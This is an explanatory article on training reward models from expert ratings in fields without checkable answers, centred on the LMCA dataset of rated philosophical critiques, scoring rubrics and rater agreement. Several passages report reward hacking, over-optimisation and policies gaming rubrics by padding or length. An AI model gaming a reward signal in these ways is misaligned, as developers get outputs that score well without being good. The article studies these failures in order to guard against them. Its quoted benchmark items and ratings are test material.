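# Training reward models on expert judgement when no answer can be checked

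## What a reward model is, and what it means to have no answer to check

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and changes so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model being trained is usually called the *policy*.

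A short program can compute the reward for a sum by comparing the result with a known answer, or for a piece of code by running a test. Researchers call the correct answer *ground truth* when they can obtain it independently of anyone's opinion of the output. No ground truth is available for an essay on free will, a forecast for 2050 or a plan for a year of laboratory work, so the reward has to start from the judgement of experts, who may disagree or be wrong.

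Philosophical argument is one example of a field with no answer to check. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected texts that argue for something (*positions*) and objections to those texts (*critiques*), and rated by hand how good each critique is, using a written scheme with several criteria. By August 2026 the collection held 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

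### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes good critiques. Training then runs in four steps:

1. The policy receives a position and writes several critiques of it.
2. Experts read some of the critiques and judge them, by giving each a rating or by picking the better of two.
3. The reward model learns from these judgements to predict what an expert would say about a critique that no expert has read.
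4. The policy writes a great many more critiques, the reward model scores all of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring critiques become likelier.

The developer can then repeat the steps, because the adjusted policy writes differently and the old judgements describe it less well. The score an expert would give is the *expert reward*. The reward model's score, which is easier to get and stands in for the expert's, is the *proxy reward*. In step 4, the policy learns only from the proxy reward.

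For a prompt x and an output y, training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward, J(π) = E[R(x, y)]. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that R can be a fixed rule or a learned model without changing the rest of the formula. The algorithm determines how rewards change the policy. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 outputs for each question and converted each reward r into an advantage, (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of those 16 rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable. Under this scheme, a reward model does no harm if it scores every critique of a position too high by the same amount, but it does if it ranks the critiques in the wrong order.

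Having experts score every output in step 4 would take too long. Cooper and colleagues take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. At ten minutes each, rating them all would take nearly 890,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

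A reward model learns from a finite set of judgements, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so almost every text it scores is missing from its training data. Pan and colleagues note that as training changes the policy, its outputs drift further from the ones the experts saw, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If training goes too far, the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert reward falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

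Step 3 already exists for the rated critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an open-weight language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, that learned to predict the experts' ratings of critiques it had not seen. The same post presents training a policy against that judge as the natural next step.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks by asking non-experts to compare clips one or two seconds long. These people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research programme based on this approach. It separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and assumes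 that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. For tasks where people cannot judge the outcome either, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue before a human judge.

### When a program can do the checking

Training on checkable answers skips steps 2 and 3. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* required the final answer in a fixed format so that a rule could compare it with the solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases. During this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* deliberately used no learned reward models for these tasks, because policies had exploited the flaws of such models in long training runs (*reward hacking*) and retraining the reward model each time would have taken a lot of computation.

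For tasks with no answer to check, DeepSeek-R1's developers had to use a reward model. They trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times with the order shuffled. The reward was meant to capture human preferences, but it was based on judgements from a *model judge*, a language model that evaluates outputs. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

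A reward model can be used even when the correct answer is known. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that decides whether a response matches the correct answer, which is free-form text. The model can make mistakes, but anyone with the answer can catch them. The report's example of a task without a definitive ground truth is creative writing, where the reward model has only the question and the response to judge from.

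Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check's results closely match the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to the degree to which the task has these properties. Writing an answer key or a good set of test cases can give a task some of them. This takes work, but each check afterwards takes almost no effort.

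A developer might hope to skip the experts by training a model only on checkable problems and relying on the skill to carry over to philosophy. Cooper and colleagues had models rate critiques with and without extended reasoning, a skill that they suspect models learn mainly from mathematics and code. In 2025 the reasoning helped some models and hurt others, and the differences were mostly small. In a small evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, ranking error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it. Ranking error is the share of critique pairs that the model put in the wrong order, weighted by how far apart the expert had placed them. Some carry-over therefore now looks likely, but measuring it requires critiques that experts have already rated.

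### Four ways to lack an answer

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) groups alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as "fuzzy" domains that are hard to supervise. This grouping is convenient for an engineer, but it covers four situations, and an expert's judgement is evidence of something different in each.

Cooper and colleagues call a question *conceptual* if no one can look up the answer and there is no agreed procedure for finding it, but argument can still make progress on it. One example is whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is the best moral theory. A hard problem in mathematics does not qualify, however long it goes unsolved, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

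An expert's verdict on utilitarianism is weak evidence, since equally well-informed people reach the opposite verdict. An expert's verdict on a particular argument is stronger evidence. For example, if a defender of utilitarianism has limited the theory to finite cases, philosophers on both sides can see that the objection that it breaks down when utilities are infinite doesn't apply. One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three raters gave 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 to a critique claiming that the first premise already contains an "ought", presumably because that premise only reports what someone believes. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a critique claiming that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise.

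Such a rating is evidence of whether an argument meets the standards of people practised in arguments of that kind. Cooper and colleagues admit that it is hard to give a theoretical reason why arguments should be easier to judge than conclusions. They argue from experience that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments matter. That is a reasonable ground for using the ratings, but the ratings will not reflect a flaw that the whole field overlooks.

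Some questions have a definite answer that comes too late to use in training. For example, no one can check until 2050 whether a treaty signed this year is still in force then. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a population. An expert's judgement on such a question is a prediction of a fact, and it is good evidence to the extent that the same expert's earlier predictions came true. Developers can measure that record on questions that resolve within months, but an expert who predicts well one year ahead may not do so twenty-five years ahead.

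Some answers can be checked, but not as often as training requires. Ye and Benton had a model write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given research proposal. Anyone could find out how good a plan is by carrying out both it and the rival plans. But training with full supervision used up to roughly 100,000 scored outputs, far too many to score by running experiments. An expert's rating is therefore used as an estimate of how valuable the experiment would turn out to be, though in this study a stronger language model stood in for the expert. A developer can check some of these ratings by running a handful of the experiments, which isn't possible with ratings of a philosophical critique.

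Under approval voting, people may vote for as many candidates as they like. A critique in the dataset objects that a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C still has to guess whether C can win before deciding to support B. Whether the voter has to guess is a matter of logic, but whether that counts against approval voting is partly a matter of values, because it depends on how much one minds an election that favours shrewd voters over straightforward ones. Four raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35, and each score combines a judgement of the logic with a judgement of how much the problem matters. The first is evidence about voting systems, but the second is evidence of what the rater cares about, and there a political scientist has no obvious authority over a bus driver. Leike and colleagues put the question of whose preferences should count outside their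 scope, and hold that reward modelling is neutral on it. Even if it is, choosing the raters also means choosing which values go into the ratings.

One page of a strategy paper can easily contain all four kinds of question. A single score for the whole paper then reflects a mix of them in unknown proportions.

### Too few experts, or experts out of their depth

Obtaining expert judgement is a separate problem from deciding what it is evidence of. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. Over the years, the emphasis has shifted from quantity to difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of quantity with an office-cleaning robot. The right measure of its work might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but no one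 has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns from something easier to check, such as visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on difficulty, defining scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that stays effective once they reach broadly human-level performance.

When experts can judge the work but are too few or too slow, their judgements are still sound. However, the reward model has little to learn from, and it falls out of date during policy training unless new judgements keep coming. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, distinguishes a shortage of labels from a delay in getting them, since slow judgements serve continuous training badly even when there are enough of them. A small set of ratings also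 makes test results uncertain. A reward model partly makes up for the scarcity of expert judgement, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects it to be less accurate than the expensive oversight it replaces, and typically weaker than the policy it scores.

When experts cannot judge the work unaided, errors enter at step 2 and affect every later step. A reward model could predict the experts' ratings perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. If the experts all miss the same flaw, collecting more of their ratings would not help, and testing the model against those ratings would not reveal the problem. The experts themselves need help judging the work, for instance from an assistant that points out flaws, or through debate.

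Shlegeris argues that people who work on oversight worry too much that overseers will be unable to recognize a dangerous action, and too little about the cost of checking for one. He expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of these models would go unnoticed if a project spent its whole budget examining it, but quite plausible that it would go unnoticed in the few minutes each action gets in practice. An experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how a time limit can make people unable to do a task. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four of the five participants averaged 49%. With the full half hour, most educated adults should be able to answer the questions.

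Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are less hopeful that more time would help. They write that on hard enough examples, people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and unlimited time. The two views are compatible if they concern different tasks, and it is unknown how often each applies to rated critiques. One could give the raters a day instead of ten minutes on a sample of critiques and see whether the ratings change. If they do, the quick ratings were too hasty. If they don't, either the quick ratings were right or the raters are missing a flaw that they would not find even in a week.

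## Choosing what to ask the experts

Experts can judge the conclusion of a philosophical or strategic text, such as whether utilitarianism is true, or they can judge how well an argument supports or undermines that conclusion. A reward model trained on verdicts about utilitarianism would mostly learn which side the raters were on. A policy trained against it would learn to take that side, whether or not its arguments were good.

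Cooper and colleagues ask experts to judge arguments, and support this choice with four theses. On philosophical questions, arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. They are easier still to evaluate alongside the claims and theories they respond to. Sometimes a rater can judge an argument more easily on separate dimensions than as a whole. Finally, evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

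Two objections to utilitarianism illustrate the third thesis. One appeals to trolley cases, in which killing one person to save several seems wrong to many people even though the outcome is better. The other appeals to infinite utilities. The trolley objection is more central but will always rest on intuition, while the infinity objection is much harder to argue with. A rater can make these judgements without having a view on whether utilitarianism is true.

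For the fourth thesis, Cooper and colleagues point out that people typically reach philosophical conclusions through arguments. This shows that people rely on arguments, but testing whether arguments lead them to the right conclusions requires questions with known answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written justifications from teams that had worked on 17 such problems, including syllogisms, probability questions and working out where someone took a photograph. Raters saw two justifications for the same problem and picked the better-reasoned one. When one team's answer was more accurate, six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning picked that team's justification 74.4% of the time, and crowdworkers did so 62.2% of the time. The experts judged only nine of the problems. On the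 justifications that both groups judged, the figures were 76% for experts and 66% for crowdworkers.

Better-looking arguments therefore tend to accompany better answers. But on a probability question that teams got right only 7% of the time, the experts chose the more accurate team's justification in 44% of cases, slightly worse than chance. The experts could also have worked out some of the answers themselves and marked down justifications that reached the wrong one. Nobody can check an answer about free will that way, so 74.4% probably overestimates how well argument quality would indicate the truth in philosophy.

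### Seven scores for each critique

The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), grew from 951 rated critiques in September 2025 to 1,461 in August 2026. The positions come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and language models, among other sources, and cover ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. A rater gives each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. The table lists the seven scores and shows how three raters scored the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is".

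| Criterion | What the score measures | Critique that finds the "ought" in the first premise | Critique that finds it in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
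| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the criticism | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The two critiques look alike because both accept that the argument is logically valid, deny that it gets from "is" to "ought", and are clear. But the first premise is a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it can be true whether or not Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second premise, that all her beliefs are true, does include a moral claim, because the premise must imply that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, for the argument to work.

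Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, missed the difference. It gave the failed critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, reasoning that the first premise contains a hidden "ought" in the content of the belief. A developer who saw only the overall scores would learn only that the model was wrong by almost the whole scale. The separate scores show that it agreed with the raters about the critique's target and clarity but misjudged the logic.

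Models wrote 478 of the first 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues generated a large number of critiques, had their best model judges rate them all, and added those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This directs the experts' time to critiques where model judges are least reliable, but the resulting mix of texts is odd. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that a model could do well on the dataset by recognising writing styles. Raters can often tell who wrote a critique even though this is hidden from them.

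In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, before any training on the ratings, Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below, but to only 10% of the human-written critiques rated equally low. Fluent, confident prose may have misled the model. The way critiques were selected could also explain some of the gap, since those that model judges overrate were more likely to enter the dataset.

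Many positions have only one critique, or only bad ones, so there are few chances to test whether a judge can tell good and bad critiques of the same position apart. Raters fill in seven scores, but the published benchmark uses only the overall rating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings.

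### An exact definition that raters apply differently

The scoring guide defines centrality and strength as proportions. Suppose a position argues that X and Y are each independently 50% likely and that either would establish Z, making Z 75% likely. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength is the proportion by which the critique would reduce a reader's confidence in the claims it attacks. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the whole position that the critique refutes.

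These definitions are precise, but raters still apply them differently because critics rarely state which claim they are attacking. Suppose a critique says that approval voting fails a test every voting system must pass, but the test is actually unimportant. One rater thinks the critique attacks the claim that approval voting passes the tests that matter, and gives it 1 for centrality and 0.2 for strength. Another thinks it attacks the claim that approval voting passes this particular test, and gives it 0.2 for centrality and 1 for strength. Both raters have followed the guide, and the product of centrality and strength is 0.2 in both cases.

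The same thing happened with the real critique of approval voting, that voters have to guess whether the candidate they hate can win. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and the other gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products were 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they don't try to settle disagreements about strength or centrality separately, and they score models only on the product. They still collect both numbers because rating them separately helps raters think and understand one another's ratings.

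Correctness is roughly the proportion of a critique's claims that are true, and large disagreements about it often arose simply because raters had estimated the proportion by eye and got it wrong. Even when a score is defined, raters have to agree on what they are measuring and then measure it carefully. A reward model trained on centrality alone would partly learn each rater's habits in dividing up an ambiguous critique.

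The product has its own weakness as a reward. Under the guide, a critique with nine bad arguments and one good one should generally get the same product as the good argument alone. This is fair to a human critic, but a policy rewarded only on the product would have an incentive to list every objection it could think of. The correctness and single issue scores would reflect the padding, and the overall score takes errors and extraneous material into account.

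### Where judging the argument means judging the conclusion

If arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, raters who disagree about a conclusion should still be able to agree on the strength of an argument for it. Cooper and colleagues report one case in which raters held opposite views of a critique's conclusion but, after discussion, largely agreed on how strong the critique was. They also describe hard cases where this does not work.

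One position holds that lack of money does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. A critique of this position is that it seems odd to call a person born without legs free to walk, but a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree, when both have lived under the same constraint. This is an intuition pump, an example that works by drawing a reaction from the reader. All four raters gave it 1 for centrality. For strength they gave 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and they still disagreed after discussion. Under the guide, raters combine their own reaction with a guess at the average person's. But a reader who finds the example compelling is probably already inclined to accept the critique's conclusion, so rating the strength of an argument like this is not much less partisan than judging whether it is right.

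Another position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary and compensating them fairly. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the objection was "priced in", meaning compatible with the position and obvious to anyone who would write it. Someone who proposes forced relocation with compensation has presumably noticed that people may not want to move, but raters have to guess whether this hypothetical author has also considered a right to stay.

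Cooper and colleagues treat this difficulty as support for their thesis about context, since a longer position would make clear what its author already knows. That seems right in this case, but it is also a convenient explanation, because almost any disagreement can be attributed to missing background. A direct test would have raters score the same critiques before and after someone adds the background to the position.

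In the third kind of case, a position rests on a contested view, such as the existence of God, and the critique simply asserts the opposite. Under the guide, a critique that disagrees without giving a reason should get a low score. This rule applies to strength but not to correctness, for which raters enter their own credence in any claim they cannot settle. An atheist and a believer who both follow the guide will therefore give the same critique different correctness scores.

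A less obvious version involves the position that choosing a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position relies on person-affecting views, which hold that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find these views intuitive, but there are well-known objections to them. The critique looks fairly strong at face value, but weaker to a rater who considers those objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two approaches and did not always agree on the right balance. They found that differences in interpreting the texts caused far more disagreement than differences over conclusions, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

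### Comparisons, scores, rubrics and comments

Another choice is the form of the judgement. Experts can pick the better of two critiques, score each one, list criteria for the specific case, or explain in prose what is wrong.

A comparison takes the least time. In a study by Marcoci and colleagues, experts needed a median of 14 seconds per choice and crowdworkers 9, mostly because both groups had already read the texts in earlier pairs. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, since ten critiques of one position make 45 pairs. The researchers found that they could skip many pairs with little loss of accuracy by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

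Each choice between two texts shows only which one the rater ranks higher. If every critique of a position is bad, the data won't show that the winner is only the least bad. Raters also have to combine all the differences between two texts into one answer, and they may be guessing if they can't call a tie. A ranking provides most of what the algorithm needs when training uses advantages within a group of outputs, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, but it isn't enough to show whether a policy can write a really strong critique.

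An absolute score carries that information, and a developer can always turn scores into comparisons later. Scores also show which mistakes matter. For example, if an expert gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them is almost no mistake at all. But people and models use a scale differently. When Cooper and colleagues compared models' overall scores with the experts' by mean squared error, only a few frontier models did better than always guessing the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. Many of the others may have ranked the critiques sensibly but used the wrong part of the scale. The middle of the scale is also vague. When raters gave scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 that differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes could find no concrete reason for the difference, while the difference between scores of 0.01 and 0.1 usually had one.

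LMCA uses the same rubric for every critique and scores several dimensions separately. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this an analytic rubric in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They contrast it with an atomic rubric, in which each criterion is a small proposition that the output satisfies or fails.

*MoReBench* (2025) describes a separate atomic rubric for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Like LMCA, it is designed to grade a model's reasoning, mainly the text before the final answer, instead of the verdict. The 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something the reasoning is fundamentally flawed without, to −3, for an error that makes it harmful or invalid. A second expert revised each rubric. The experts were asked for criteria that most good responses would meet whatever they concluded,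 and reviewers were told to remove any that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject.

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition has to decide whether to go on when Alex, a climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns 3 points for considering that illness in the strongest climber could signal danger for the others, and 3 more for stating a clear conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

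To test whether the rubrics favoured one side, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance. A test with only 30 dilemmas could have missed a small bias, but probably not a large one. Both averages are low for philosophers at their best, perhaps partly because they had only about 500 words and partly because philosophers disagree about which considerations are essential.

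Writing 20 or more criteria takes much longer than giving a score, but the expert does it only once per dilemma. A model judge can then check any number of responses against them. In one trial, the open model GPT-oss-120b checked 7,176 response-criterion pairs for $1.91. An LMCA rating applies to only one critique, so each new critique of the same position needs its own rating. This is a strong argument for rubrics when the policy writes thousands of answers to each prompt.

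The main failure of a case-specific rubric is that it rewards mentioning things. Longer reasoning meets more criteria, and in three families of models the smallest model came first, apparently because it wrote out more of its steps. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score per 1,000 characters. A model that averages 0.4 in 1,000 characters then beats one that averages 0.7 in 2,000, since the second falls to 0.35. This correction put the largest model first in all three families. A ranking that reverses when scores are adjusted for length is weak evidence about which model reasons better. *Position* (2026), a critique of such evaluations, objects that the correction favours minimal answers that satisfy the criteria without showing any reasoning. It adds that the considerations a model lists can differ from those it uses.

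A fairer test of what models notice might be to give them the same task as the philosophers, writing rubrics for the dilemmas. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) does this and checks whether the models' rubrics include the moral point of each human criterion.

Experts also make mistakes when they write rubrics. The Himalayan rubric gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the dilemma only calls Alex the most reliable. It also takes away 3 points for any claim that one option is universally correct, which penalises anyone who believes that no research justifies risking a colleague's life. A rubric written in advance also gives no credit for good points its writer didn't think of. This may matter little for moral advice on familiar problems, but it could be serious for critiques of philosophical arguments, because the most valuable critique is often one that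 nobody expected. An expert who reads such a critique afterwards can still recognise its value.

Written feedback carries the most information but takes experts the most effort. A score of 0 on the first Aunt Dahlia critique doesn't show a model what went wrong, whereas a single sentence could explain that reporting someone's belief is not the same as asserting it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes that writing out model reasoning for each critique demands far more of experts than scoring it, and that LMCA has few comments. Prose is also hard to compare or average across raters, and someone has to turn it into a number before it can serve as a reward, unless the training method can use the text directly, as Ye and Benton's does.

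Experts don't need to comment on everything, though. When LMCA's raters disagree widely and one then revises a score, the new rating can come with a few sentences on what changed the rater's mind, such as an interpretation they had overlooked.

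## Choosing the experts and measuring their agreement

A developer who wants ratings of critiques has to decide whose to collect. A doctorate in philosophy or ten years in a foreign ministry shows that someone has practised, but practice improves judgement only under certain conditions.

### When practice produces good judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of expert intuition, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that experts can develop intuitions worth trusting if their environment is regular, so that what they observe now predicts what will happen later, and if they practise for a long time with prompt feedback. A fire commander soon finds out whether a floor held. Someone who forecasts a region's politics twenty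 years ahead works in a far less regular environment, and the feedback comes too late to learn from. Kahneman and Klein also warn against relying on an expert's confidence, because people feel sure of a judgement when the information in front of them fits together neatly, which can happen even when the judgement is wrong.

Philosophers get some such feedback on their arguments but none on their conclusions, since no event ever shows that one of them was wrong about free will. A student who calls an inference valid may hear a counterexample within a minute, and logic is a highly regular environment. But when a thought experiment fails to convince half a seminar, the only feedback is other people's reactions, and learning from those mainly teaches philosophers to predict what other philosophers will find compelling. The same rater may therefore deserve trust on the Aunt Dahlia critiques, which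 depend on logic, and much less on whether a person born without legs is free to walk. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness within a profession fractionated expertise.

Even without an outside check, a developer can test whether a person judges different cases differently and gives the same judgement when a case is repeated. James Shanteau, David Weiss and colleagues proposed in *Performance-Based Assessment of Expertise* (2002) that any expert should be able to do both. Their index divides the variance of a person's judgements across cases by the variance across repeats of the same case. Suppose a rater scores twenty critiques twice, a month apart. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across critiques and 0.1 across repeat readings, the variances are 0.09 and 0.01, and the index is 9.

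This test takes little work, because a developer only has to add some old critiques to a rater's queue. It exposes people who score at random or give nearly everything the same score. But a rater who scored critiques purely by their length would do extremely well on it. A low index is therefore a good reason to drop a rater, but a high one doesn't show that the rater is responding to the right thing. An endorsement from another expert doesn't show this either if nobody has checked that expert's own judgement.

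### Agreement beyond chance

The usual next step is to check whether the experts agree with each other. Agreement is evidence of *reliability*, which means that repeated or independent judgements come out the same. Experts can agree even if their judgements lack *validity*, which means measuring the quality they are supposed to measure.

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two experts give the same verdict. Suppose two experts label 100 critiques as sound or unsound. Both say "sound" on 20 and both say "unsound" on 60, so they agree on 80%. Of the 20 on which they disagree, each expert calls 10 sound.

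Luck would produce much of this agreement. Each expert calls 30 critiques sound and 70 unsound. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "sound" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the critiques and "unsound" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts actually fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

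Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose the experts both say "unsound" on 80 critiques, never both say "sound", and disagree on the other 20, split 10 and 10 as before. They still agree on 80%, but chance would give 82%, so kappa is −0.11. Two raters can therefore reach a high percentage agreement by rejecting most of what they read. LMCA could have this problem, because its average overall score is only a little over 0.3.

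For scores on a continuous scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation. One common version is

ICC = V(critiques) / (V(critiques) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(critiques) is the variance due to real differences between critiques, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being more lenient than others, and V(rest) is all other variance, including a rater's unusual view of one critique and plain mistakes. With variances of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.02, the ICC is 0.75. Another version leaves out V(raters), because being equally lenient towards every critique doesn't change how a rater ranks them, and gives 0.82. This second version suits training that compares critiques only with others of the same position, provided the same rater scores all the critiques of that position.

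Both versions of the ICC depend on how much the critiques vary. If the same raters judge critiques of similar quality, so that V(critiques) falls to 0.01, the first ICC drops to 0.25, even though the raters are no more careless. A policy will produce sets like this once it stops writing bad critiques, so agreement measured on critiques of mixed quality overstates how reliable the same experts will be late in training.

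### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in LMCA's first release, so it matters a lot whether other raters would have given similar scores. Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two ratings as half the difference in the overall score plus half a weighted average of the differences on the separate criteria. Three of Cooper's colleagues differed from Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques by 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 on average.

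A later, more thorough test used a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, all without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only for a reason to do with the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

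On the whole set, the raters' first scores were on average between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the mean of everyone's final scores, and their own final scores were between 0.058 and 0.069 away. On the critiques that all six had rated, these distances fell from 0.064–0.149 to 0.044–0.065. In nearly all the cases where raters had disagreed widely, no two of them ended more than 0.3 apart. The average distances are better evidence of agreement, because 0.3 is a loose standard on a scale where the average critique scores about 0.3.

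Apart from reading the texts differently, raters most often disagreed because they expected different amounts of detail before counting a critique as a refutation. Some disagreements were about substance, such as whether a line of argument was basically correct. Three disagreements remained large at the end. In one, raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. The other two concerned the critiques about the person born without legs and about forced relocation.

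Raters who talk for eight hours may converge because they correct each other's mistakes, or because they get tired of disagreeing with colleagues. The distances don't distinguish between these explanations, because each rater's distance from the group's final average shrinks whenever the group converges, whether or not it converges on the truth. Telling raters to resist conformity may help, but people are poor judges of why they changed their minds.

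One result does favour the correction of errors. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper reviewed nearly all of her own with the best model judges' verdicts at hand. Her distance from the eventual group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. All the raters finished between 0.058 and 0.069 from that average, so at least 70% of the fall in her distance came before the discussion began. She thought rereading had helped much more than the models had. This is one person, and the others may have moved towards her in the meetings, since she knew the dataset best. But if the result holds for other raters, a second look without discussion would give a developer most of the benefit. Discussion takes more expert time. The meetings took about nine minutes per critique, or roughly 35 to 50 minutes of expert time with four to six people present. At that rate, LMCA's 1,461 critiques would take around a thousand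 hours of expert time.

### Research proposals and the TASTE benchmark

A better test of conformity would compare the judgements of people who have discussed a case with those of people who weren't part of the discussion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected judgements that allow this comparison for *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026. It measures how often a model prefers the same AI safety research proposal as an experienced researcher.

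Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by full-time researchers, worked out what questions might have prompted them, and wrote new proposals in answer to such questions. After several rounds of filtering, three proposals of 200 to 250 words remained for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these proposals, with four assigned to each question. An overall score of 1 meant typical language-model output, and 5 meant the level of a full-time researcher. The researchers also scored the research question and the approach separately, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.

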